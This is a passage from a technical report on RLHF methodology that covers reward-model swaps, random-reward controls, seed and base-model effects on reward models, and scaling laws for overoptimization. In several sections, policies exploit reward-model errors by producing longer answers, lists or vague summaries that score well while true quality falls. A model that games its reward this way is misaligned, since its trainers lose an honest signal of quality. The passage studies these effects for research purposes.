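The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher trains the same starting policy separately with each of three reward models, using three policy seeds for each, at matched KL. The table shows how many tokens longer the average answer became.

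| Reward model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 64 | 62 | 62 |
| B | 20 | 25 | 21 | 22 |
| C | 38 | 44 | 41 | 41 |

The overall mean is 41.7 tokens. The standard deviation is about 2.5 across seeds within a row and about 20 across the three row means, so changing the reward model makes much more difference than changing the seed.

We can safely conclude that answers grew longer in all nine runs, and that A lengthened them by 40 tokens more than B did, with a 95% interval of about ±5. Anyone choosing among these three reward models now knows how each is likely to affect answer length, at least with this starting policy.

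The claim that reward models *in general* lengthen this policy's answers by about 42 tokens is different, because the sampled unit is now the reward model, and there are only three. The standard error is 20/√3, or about 11.5. With three observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3 (from the t distribution with two degrees of freedom) instead of 1.96. The interval is about 42 ± 50, or from −8 to 91 tokens, so the data are compatible with no average growth and with twice the growth observed.

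The three runs with A all reflect the same bias toward length, so they amount to little more than one observation of how reward models behave. Treating the nine runs as nine independent observations would give 42 ± 13 and make the growth look better established than it is.

Testing on thousands of prompts does not help either. More prompts make each entry in the table more precise, but the error from having too few is already included in the spread of 2.5 between seeds. Removing that spread completely would narrow the interval only from ±49.7 to ±49.6. It is like estimating a country's average height from three people and measuring each of them more precisely.

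Adding reward models narrows the interval. If their standard deviation stays at 20, five give about ±25 and ten give about ±14. The researcher could have got about ±15 from the same nine runs by using nine reward models with one seed each. Some repeated seeds are needed to show that seeds matter so little here, but repeating them for one or two reward models would have been enough.

All of these intervals are calculated as if the reward models were a random sample from a larger population. A handful of popular models from a public leaderboard isn't a random sample, and several may descend from the same base model. In that case, even nine reward models could provide less information than nine independent ones. The example also has only one starting policy, and another might respond differently to the same three reward models.

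The interval also doesn't explain why responses got longer. They grew by at least 20 tokens with all three reward models, which could reflect a bias toward length that the reward models share or an effect of the training algorithm under any reward. Training on a reward that contains no information is one way to tell which.

### The control: a reward that carries no information

Under GRPO, a constant reward has no effect because every advantage is zero. A random reward does change the policy, and if a behavior grows consistently under it, the cause must be on the policy side.

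Shao and colleagues, who reported the random-reward result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B described earlier, also tried several other rewards. They trained the model with GRPO and no KL penalty, and varied only the rule for rewarding an answer. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark.

| An answer earned a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| it was correct | 29.1 |
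| it matched the starting policy's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matched a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin flip came up heads | 21.4 |
| it put something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

If accuracy is the behavior under study, this is a reward swap in which the behavior persisted under every replacement reward, including random noise. Randomly rewarding 70%, 50%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds.

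Changing the starting policy had a much larger effect. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and a fine-tuned version of it got worse when it was rewarded for using the answer box or matching wrong labels. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained much less on the 2025 AIME competition problems, which are newer than its training data. Correct rewards clearly helped it most there, while the other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

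The researchers traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code, which it could not run. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code. Those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with at most 35% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. The fine-tuned OLMo2 model wrote code in 98% of its solutions, but it was correct only 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Strengthening the habit would therefore help Qwen2.5-Math-7B but hurt the OLMo2 model.

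To test this more directly, the researchers made each model begin its answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. Accuracy rose by 15 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fell by 21.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is good evidence that code helps the Qwen model, but it doesn't explain why random rewards should produce more code.

### Clipping, and the objections to it

They attribute this to GRPO's clipping step, with the limit on changes in a token's probability set at 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to reach the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only restrain decreases. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limits at 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping restrains increases too. Over many rounds, tokens that were already likely gain probability at the expense of rare ones. When the researchers disabled clipping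 in three different ways, accuracy and the share of solutions with code no longer rose reliably. But results without clipping varied widely between seeds, and some runs did well by chance.

The first version of Shao and colleagues' paper, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work. The revised abstract, from February 2026, gives clipping as the explanation, although other researchers had challenged that explanation in the meantime.

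*Exploration vs Exploitation* repeated the experiment with the same model and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. It calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This argument is weaker than it looks, because only the part due to clipping pushes in a consistent direction. The paper's experiments are more persuasive, since runs often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Without clipping, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy within 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy collapsed.

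The same paper suggests that strong models benefit because fewer of their answers are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. This could explain why strong models train more smoothly. Whether it explains the gains is less clear, because in the paper's own theoretical model the average push toward correct answers is zero, however strong the policy is.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the memorization explanation on freshly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the related hypothesis that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

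Part of the apparent gain may also come from a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat format, and that much of the improvement only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its accuracy without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers who claim improved reasoning should at least show a larger gain than better prompting achieves without training. Likewise, in RLHF, if the starting policy's answers are short only because of an odd prompt format, any training that adapts it to the format will look like length inflation.

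Memorization can't be the full explanation, however. The most informative experiment so far, from *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated problems and reversed the usual swap by changing the policy while keeping the answers and random rewards fixed. It compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one after a further 5 billion tokens of more specialized text. Both checkpoints trained on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, 16 times over. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier one gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. Since the data and rewards were the same for both checkpoints, the difference between their gains must come from the policy that was learning.

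The runs behind those averages vary so widely that a single run with random rewards is weak evidence of their typical effect. In the group that gained 4.5 points on average, one run went from 13.5% to 80%. That run accounts for more than nine-tenths of the group's total gain, and the other 15 averaged less than half a point. This spread may also help to reconcile the results with those of Wu and colleagues, because a few lucky runs among many flat ones could fairly be called unreliable improvement.

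### Using the control in RLHF

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random and wrong rewards as routine diagnostic controls. In a reward-model swap, such a control should have the same starting policy, β and algorithm as the other runs, but more seeds. The KL penalty matters especially because Shao and colleagues used none, and a penalty would hold back aimless drift. Unlike the other comparisons, this one is better matched by training steps than by KL, because the control should show what the algorithm adds during a normal run, and a policy trained on noise might take far longer to reach the same KL.

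In the invented example, suppose random rewards add 2 tokens on average. The growth under A, B and C then depends in some way on their scores. If random rewards add 21 tokens instead, a preference for length is still needed to explain A's increase of 62 tokens, but not B's increase of 22.

A random reward would have missed the suggestion-following that Soubki and colleagues observed, because that behavior depended on a reward for right answers. A second control, a reward that checks correctness automatically and ignores the behavior in question, can detect such a side effect. If answers also get longer under that reward, length may simply accompany correctness in this policy's answers, and the reward models need not favor length to produce the increase.

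The table lists the main outcomes for length, assuming that the researcher matched the optimization pressure, ran enough seeds to rule out chance, and counted tokens directly.

| Outcome | Permitted conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| B gives low scores to answers from the policy trained with A, and nobody has retrained the policy | A and B disagree about these answers | How a policy trained with B would behave |
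| Answers grow with A but not with B, and there are no other runs | The choice between A and B matters | Which of the two is unusual |
| Answers grow with A, but not with several similar reward models or a random reward | The growth is an artifact of A | Whether A's seed, base model or data caused it |
| Answers grow with every reward model, but by very different amounts | The choice among these reward models affects the amount of growth | How other reward models would behave, and what causes the growth they have in common |
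| Answers grow with every reward model, but not with a random reward | The growth depends on the scores | Whether the reward models share a taste for length or reward something that goes with it |
| Answers grow with the old labels, but not after new raters relabel the same pairs | The old labels carried a shared reward bias | Whether the old raters' preference was a mistake |
| Answers grow about equally with every reward model and with a random reward | A policy-side cause is enough to produce the growth | Whether the reward models also favor length |
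| Answers grow in training with A, but not in best-of-n with A at a similar KL | A's ranking of the starting policy's answers doesn't fully explain the growth | Whether the algorithm or newly discovered answers explain the rest |
| With one reward model, answers grow from one starting policy but not from another | The growth depends on the starting policy | How much to attribute to the policy and how much to the reward, which has no unique answer |

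## Retraining the reward model with a new seed or a different base model

When a behavior turns out to be an artifact of one reward model, retraining that model and changing only the seed, the base model or the preference data each time can show which of these is responsible. The fullest experiment on seeds still seems to be the 2023 one by Eisenstein and colleagues. Its reward models are small by current standards, with 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Later studies use newer models but change only the fine-tuning seed or switch between published base models.

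### Equal accuracy, different choices

The experiment covered three tasks. In TL;DR, the policy summarizes Reddit posts. In Helpfulness, it writes the assistant's next reply in a conversation. In XSum/NLI, it summarizes news articles and is rewarded for staying consistent with them.

The 25 reward models for each task and size (five pretraining seeds, with five fine-tuning seeds each) were nearly equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, XL, they identified the preferred TL;DR summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across the 25. For Helpfulness, the average was 69.2% and the standard deviation was 0.6 points. A developer choosing by accuracy would have had little reason to pick one over another.

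The differences appeared when the reward models selected answers. Each XL reward model chose the best of 64 TL;DR summaries, and the others scored its choices. An unselected summary scored 0.67 on average.

| Source of the score | Average score of the chosen summaries | Gain over an unselected summary |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose them | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Reward models with the same pretraining seed | 2.63 | 1.96 |
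| Reward models with other pretraining seeds | 2.35 | 1.68 |

So 89% of the gain survives a change of fine-tuning seed, and 76% survives a change of pretraining seed. If the scores follow a bell curve, these percentages also estimate the correlation between two reward models' scores for summaries of the same post. We can check this another way. For bell-shaped scores with correlation ρ, two reward models choose the same one of two summaries with probability

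1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

The observed rates were 86% with the same pretraining seed and 78% with different ones, which correspond to correlations of 0.90 and 0.77.

Given 16 summaries instead of two, XL reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners 60% of the time, compared with 43% for those that shared a pretraining seed. The rate for different pretraining seeds was above half at all three sizes, on both Helpfulness and TL;DR. Two reward models can disagree 60% of the time even when their scores have a correlation of about 0.77, because several of the 16 summaries will usually be close to the top. The disagreement rate is also little evidence of whether they differ on any particular behavior. For example, they could choose different summaries every time and still choose equally long ones.

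These reward models are a clear case of underspecification, in which models that do equally well on held-out data behave differently on new kinds of input. Tens of thousands of labels narrow down how a reward model should score typical pairs, but many scoring rules fit those pairs about equally well, and the seeds help determine which one training finds.

Most researchers can't change the pretraining seed, so it matters how much of the gap between reward models a new fine-tuning seed can reveal. For XL reward models on TL;DR, the reward model that chose the summaries scored them 0.53 points higher than reward models with other pretraining seeds did. Changing only the fine-tuning seed revealed 0.25 points of that gap, or 47%. At the smallest size, it revealed only 27%. On Helpfulness, with the best of 32 replies, the share rose from 36% at the smallest size to 59% at the largest. Changing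 the fine-tuning seed may therefore become a more useful test as reward models grow, but three sizes of one architecture are weak evidence of how modern reward models behave.

As RLHF on TL;DR went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries became less correlated, especially when β was small and when the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to the policy moving away from the preference data. That is probably right, but another reason may be that a strongly optimized policy tends to produce similar answers, and reward models will agree less about the order of five summaries that barely differ.

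### What averaging removes

If each reward model makes its own mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel many of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models, some varying only the fine-tuning seed and others varying the pretraining seed. They used XL-size reward models to choose the best of 64 TL;DR summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summary with one from the starting policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with single reward models, 87.3% with ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90% with ensembles that varied the pretraining seed.

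These gains are modest, and a simple calculation suggests why. With a correlation of 0.76 between reward models, about 24% of the variance in each model's scores is specific to that model. Averaging five models cuts that part to about 5% and leaves the shared 76% unchanged. The shared part includes real quality but also any errors common to all five, and it is impossible to distinguish the two using only the scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the more general point that averaging cancels the component on which judges disagree but not the errors they share.

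The benefit was much larger under strong optimization. The next table shows scores from the larger reward model for Helpfulness policies trained with the smallest reward models. The ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

| β | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

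At β = 0.1, the choice of reward model hardly matters. At β = 0.025, the policy trained against a single reward model writes answers that score far worse than those it wrote at β = 0.1. Using an ensemble with different pretraining seeds prevents most of this damage, while varying only the fine-tuning seed prevents little of it. Much of the overoptimization therefore came from errors that depend on the pretraining seed. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also had the best tradeoff between reward and KL, so weaker effective optimization is unlikely to explain their benefit.

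But even the best ensemble fell from 1.75 to 1.22, and the table may understate the problem. In evaluations by PaLM 2, the separate language model used as a more independent judge, ensembles also had higher win rates than single reward models, but further optimization made the policy worse in more cases.

### List-making in three of five

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that ensembles failed to prevent. They trained policies with five reward models of the middle size, each with a different pretraining seed, and with the mean of their scores.

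About 8% of the responses in the Helpfulness preference data were lists, with little difference between preferred and rejected responses. After RLHF, lists made up roughly 50% of the responses from policies trained with three of the five reward models, and from those trained with the ensemble.

The preference behind this may have been tiny. If the starting policy also wrote lists 8% of the time, moving to 50% would multiply the odds by 11.5. These runs used β = 0.05, so the optimal policy would reach 50% if lists scored just 0.12 points higher than other replies (0.05 × ln 11.5). Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater would then choose the list 53% of the time. Such a small preference would barely affect held-out accuracy. A reward model with no preference would leave the share at 8%, while one with a preference of 0.24 would raise it to 91%. Small differences between reward model seeds could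 therefore produce large differences between policies.

Only three of the five pretraining seeds produced the list habit, which is too few to support Eisenstein and colleagues' conclusion that all members of the ensemble score answers with such habits higher. If we treat the five seeds as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of seeds that would produce the habit runs from about 15% to 95%. The habit is clearly not a quirk of a single reward model, but it could occur in nearly all such reward models or only a minority of them.

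The ensemble's result gives only a hint about this, because a mean can favor lists when only some of its members do. If three members scored lists 0.12 higher and the other two scored them the same as paragraphs, the mean would favor lists by only 0.07, and the optimal policy would write them about 27% of the time. The real ensemble reached roughly 50%, which suggests that the other two reward models also favored lists and that their policies didn't fully exploit this. This argument depends heavily on an ideal formula that real training only approximates. A direct test would take little work. It would involve rewriting the lists from the ensemble's policy as paragraphs with the same content and checking which version each of the five reward models scores higher.

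Chance variation between policy runs could also explain a three-to-two split. Two recent papers show how large that variation can be, although neither concerns lists. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two different rewards, using three seeds for each, and measured how much their behavior depended on their stated reasoning. With the accuracy reward, the results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign depended on the seed. Runs varied by more than the difference between the two rewards. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared three seeds for each of five training methods and three base models. The typical standard deviation across seeds in a political agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the combination. The paper suggests this may be partly because GRPO policies sample different answers under different seeds and so earn different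 rewards. With only one policy run per reward model, it is hard to tell a reward model that doesn't favor lists from a run that never learned to write them.

Other habits were more uniform across reward models. In TL;DR, summaries grew substantially longer with all five reward models. With the ensemble, both the summaries and the longest passage copied from the post doubled in length. Preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, so these habits may have started with the raters' preferences. In XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter with all five and contained fewer numbers. A vague summary has fewer details that could conflict with the article, so writing vaguely may be an easy strategy under any reward for consistency.

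This is better evidence of shared reward bias than the lists are, and a random-reward control would make it stronger. Even without one, the algorithm itself seems unlikely to push consistently toward longer summaries, because the same algorithm and the same kind of policy lengthened them in one summarization task and shortened them in the other.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain why disagreement among the reward models gave no warning by pointing to earlier work, in which ensembles measured uncertainty well near the boundary between two choices but underestimated it far from the training data. An answer twice the usual length is far from anything the raters compared. If all five reward models learned that somewhat longer answers are somewhat better, they may all apply that rule to lengths where it no longer holds. Their agreement there reflects similar extrapolation and is weak evidence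 that the scores are right.

### Seeds in newer reward models

Recent results support the same conclusion, but they mostly concern scores on fixed answers and don't show whether the effects carry over to a trained policy.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports retraining a reward model with five seeds and testing each version on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which a reward model must usually pick the one correct answer out of four. The overall score varied by only about 0.011 across seeds, but the score on one part of the benchmark, Ties, varied by 0.072. Ties contains questions with many correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and penalizes reward models that strongly favor one correct answer over another. Five training runs with the *same* seed varied by only 0.008 on Ties, so hardware and software randomness explains little of the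 variation across seeds.

Underspecification would predict that pattern. The training data constrain the scores when one answer is right and the others are wrong, so the seed matters little. When several answers are equally good, the data may not favor any of them, and chance has more influence. Many side effects of RLHF involve choices between equally good answers, such as whether to present the same advice as a list or a paragraph. An average benchmark score can therefore look stable across seeds even when the preferences that produce side effects vary.

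*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports differences that look larger. The researchers froze Gemma-2B-IT and trained ten separate scoring layers on top of it with the same data. The variance of the ten scores for a single response ranged from 3 to 14. This is weaker evidence than it looks because raw scores from different reward models have no common zero. Comparing score differences between two responses to the same prompt would avoid this problem.

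*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned language models on the same instructions with three seeds and tested them for cognitive biases. Some biases were consistent across seeds, while others were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Averaging over the seeds recovered a stable pattern. The study didn't test reward models, but a few fine-tuning seeds might also be enough to separate the effects of the seed from lasting tendencies of the base model in their case.

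### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Changing the base model alters much more than changing the seed. Model families differ in their pretraining text, architecture and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), and usually in their fine-tuning before reward modeling. The choice of base model affects accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* finds that the best choice can improve performance by up to 14% over the most common one. The effect on preferences is harder to see, since two equally accurate reward models may reward different things.

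Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score a large set of single words as answers to 54 short prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Psychologists had already sorted these words into "agency" words, which concern individual goals, such as *freedom* and *success*, and "communion" words, which concern relationships, such as *love* and *family*.

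The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d), a medium-sized difference. Half of the prompts asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest, and the pattern reversed on those. This makes it unlikely that some reward models simply score certain words higher whatever the question.

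Both the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, but the difference was larger for the Gemma-based models. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

Public reward models also differ in size, data and training method. For example, three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, which are similar in size, using identical preference data and training settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the public Skywork collection, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training and stopped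 shrinking about a third of the way through.

The researchers then used a different data collection and varied the amount from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. The source of the data mattered less than the amount. A reward model built on a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, favored communion even more than Gemma's, and its gap with the other two remained after training on about 100,000 pairs, so an amount of data that is enough for one pair of base models may not be enough for another.

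A large gap also appeared between two published reward models, one Llama-based and one Gemma-based, trained on more than 630,000 preferences. Their developers used a method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases. So a large dataset doesn't guarantee that the gap will close, but we can't tell from this pair how an ordinary reward model would behave with that much data.

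The controlled experiments fixed the random seeds and seem to have produced one reward model for each combination of base model and dataset, so a single Llama–Gemma pair couldn't rule out that the differences came from the seed. But the same difference appears among the ten public reward models, in most of the controlled runs, and in the base models themselves. Both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions of Llama gave agency words relatively higher probability than their Gemma counterparts, and Gemma's versions did the same for communion words. Inheritance from the base model is therefore the most convincing explanation.

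Christian and colleagues argue that these biases matter for language models trained on such rewards, but they did not train any policies to test this. Users rarely want one-word answers, and a reward model's score for *freedom* alone may be only weakly related to its score for three paragraphs of career advice that mention freedom. The covariance formula implies that the bias causes drift only if agency-themed answers earn higher rewards *among the answers the policy actually writes*. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, which is encouraging but still far from ordinary use.

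When the policy and the reward model share a base model, as they often do, they may also share a bias. A Llama policy may already lean toward agency before RLHF, and a Llama-based reward model may then push it further the same way. Switching to a Gemma-based reward model removes that push but not the policy's initial lean. A policy that leans toward agency after training could therefore reflect its starting point, so the test has to compare how much each policy changed during training rather than how it behaves at the end.

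### When the reward model and the policy have different origins

The previous section suggested starting with the broadest swap the budget allows, but a new base model can also change how well RLHF works. Malik and colleagues started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B, and trained it with PPO against 17 reward models. Some reward models were built on Tulu models and others on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version of the same pretrained model.

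The table shows the most closely matched reward models, all trained with the same learning rate for one pass through the data. Where two reward models had the same listed settings, the table gives both results. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the tasks in the last column.

| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 60.0 / 59.1 | 53.6 / 53.0 | 59.5 / 60.3 |
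| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 / 71.9 | 56.4 / 55.7 | 54.5 / 55.8 |

The Llama-based reward models were better on the benchmark and at choosing among 16 of the Tulu policy's answers, but much worse for PPO. With the same preference data, switching from a Tulu base to a Llama Instruct base lowered the final result by 3.1 to 5.9 points, while results from reward models with the same listed settings differed by at most 1.3 points. Training reward models on data that didn't match the PPO prompts also lowered the result, but by less. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork data led to scores of 57.0 and 58.5.

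Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for RLHF should come from the same lineage as the policy. However, they tested only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, because others are complicated to use in PPO. Llama Instruct and Tulu also share a pretrained model, so the mismatch the researchers found lies in fine-tuning after pretraining. A Gemma- or Qwen-based reward model might do even worse with a Tulu policy, but they didn't test one.

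The reason for the drop is also unclear. The Llama-based reward models did well at best-of-16, so poor ranking of the starting policy's answers can't be the whole explanation. They may overrate new kinds of answers that the policy starts producing during training. Or their scores may vary less among a Tulu policy's answers, in which case the reward puts less pressure on the policy at the same β, and the policy hardly moves. That would fit the final scores of 54.5 and 55.8, which are close to the starting 54.1. The researchers still found the gap when they repeated the runs with β = 0.0325 instead of 0.05, but the lower β would compensate only for a spread about a third smaller. Comparing the policies at equal KL would be a better test.

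This result complicates using a swap to find the cause of a behavior. A Llama-based reward model could seem free of a length bias only because the Tulu policy barely learned from it. The change in length should therefore be reported with the KL divergence and the gain in the reward used for training.

A scoring reward model built on the policy's own base model, or a close relative of it, may also overrate what the policy writes. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. This held even among reward models with the same type of training data.

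### Which retraining to use

Each kind of retraining can rule out some sources of an artifact but not others.

| What changes | What this can expose | What can still be shared |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, including the seed | Randomness in hardware and software | Everything else |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accidents of initialization and data order | The base model's tendencies and the preference data |
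| Pretraining seed | Accidents of the pretraining run as well | The architecture, the source of the pretraining text and the preference data |
| Fine-tuned version of the same pretrained model | Tendencies added by instruction tuning or earlier RLHF | The pretrained model and the preference data |
| Model family | Tendencies of one developer's models | Habits common to most web text and the preference data |

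None of these changes touches the preference data, so a habit that survives all of them could still have come from the raters.

A good first test is best-of-n with a reward model from another family. Best-of-n doesn't need a shared tokenizer, it applies about the same pressure with every reward model, and the mismatch that weakened PPO did it no visible harm. If the behavior disappears, retraining the original reward model with new fine-tuning seeds can show whether the behavior was an accident of one run or a tendency of that reward model's base model. Results from fully retraining the policy are easier to interpret when the reward models come from the policy's own lineage. A reward model from another family is worth adding once the researcher has confirmed that the policy learns from it.

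## Overoptimization: one reward model's errors or a general result of optimizing

When Eisenstein and colleagues optimized a policy strongly against a single small reward model, its answers became much worse. Discussions of such failures often merge the claim that optimizing hard enough against any imperfect reward model leads to overoptimization with the claim that the particular bad answers depend on which reward model the policy trained with. Both could be true. Ten reward models might all ruin a policy at about the same KL, one by scoring lists too highly and another by scoring flattery too highly. Swapping one for another would then change the kind of bad answers without preventing overoptimization.

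The general claim also has weaker and stronger versions. In the weakest, an imperfect reward model only exaggerates how much the policy has improved. In stronger versions, true quality levels off or falls while the reward being optimized keeps rising. Evidence that a reward model exaggerates improvement isn't evidence that true quality will fall.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Tracking true quality through a training run takes many reliable judgments, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, and called it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher score as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing.

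The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the other pairs. They then optimized policies against these models, using best-of-n or PPO, and measured the gold score as KL grew. The gold score first rose along with the smaller model's score, then fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

Two simple curves fit the results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score is about

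best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d).

This report uses a and b for the paper's α and β because β already stands for the KL coefficient. The constant a describes how quickly quality improves early on, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

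### Where quality peaks

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The paper shows its fitted constants only in graphs, so this example uses invented numbers. Both reward models have a = 1, but b is 0.25 for one and 0.2 for the other, which is more robust.

| n | KL | Gold gain with b = 0.25 | Gold gain with b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
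| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

With b = 0.25, quality peaks at a KL of 4, or about 147 samples. With b = 0.2, it peaks at a KL of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. Swapping the reward models changes the gain by only 0.09 at 16 samples but by 0.50 at 60,000. As in the earlier example with rare, high-scoring corrections, most of the difference appears only under strong optimization.

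The reinforcement learning curve is more sensitive. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), so with a = 1, cutting b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 20.1.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Equal KL is therefore a fair basis for comparing two reward models under one method, but a poor one for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. The two methods looked more alike at equal scores from the reward model being optimized, so it is useful to compare them that way too.

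### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so quality peaked higher and later. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every size and only b changed.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

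A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, having started from a higher gold score. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between driving and gold scores was almost the same. This suggests that the reward model has more influence than the policy on when overoptimization begins, though two policies from one family are weak evidence.

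Replacing the reward model partway through training might help too. If developers split a run of total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of b · d · log k. With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.8 to 4. This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which the paper tested.

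### What a synthetic judge leaves out

A gold reward model also makes mistakes, but this design treats its scores as correct. One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small reward model chose "A sponge," which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 30,000 answers, it chose a description of a pothole as a structural vulnerability that damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored that answer at 0.55, so the experiment recorded the change from sponge to pothole as an improvement.

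Gao and colleagues' design also cannot detect biases that the gold reward model learned from people, such as a preference for long answers. They acknowledge that it omits the mismatch between labels and what people actually want. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. All of theirs use the GPT-3 architecture, so the small ones may share some of the gold model's errors.

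The gold-reward design can therefore detect artifacts of one small reward model and biases that all the small ones share, but not biases they also share with the gold model.

### Why quality falls instead of leveling off

Imperfection alone doesn't make quality fall. In the earlier best-of-16 example, half of the apparent gain was real. More generally, if quality and error are independent and bell-shaped, the real share of the gain is

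variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

This share stays the same however strong the selection is. A reward model with errors of this kind always exaggerates the improvement, but more optimization never makes the policy worse.

A fall requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy moves toward unfamiliar answers. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind are the main reason for the falls they observed. One example is the preference for length described in the previous section, which reward models may extend too far.

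Limited preference data also caps the possible improvement, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In its simplified model, every possible answer has an independent, bell-shaped quality with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers are relevant to a given prompt. The paper proves that no policy based on M comparisons can improve on the starting policy by more than

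σ · √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))).

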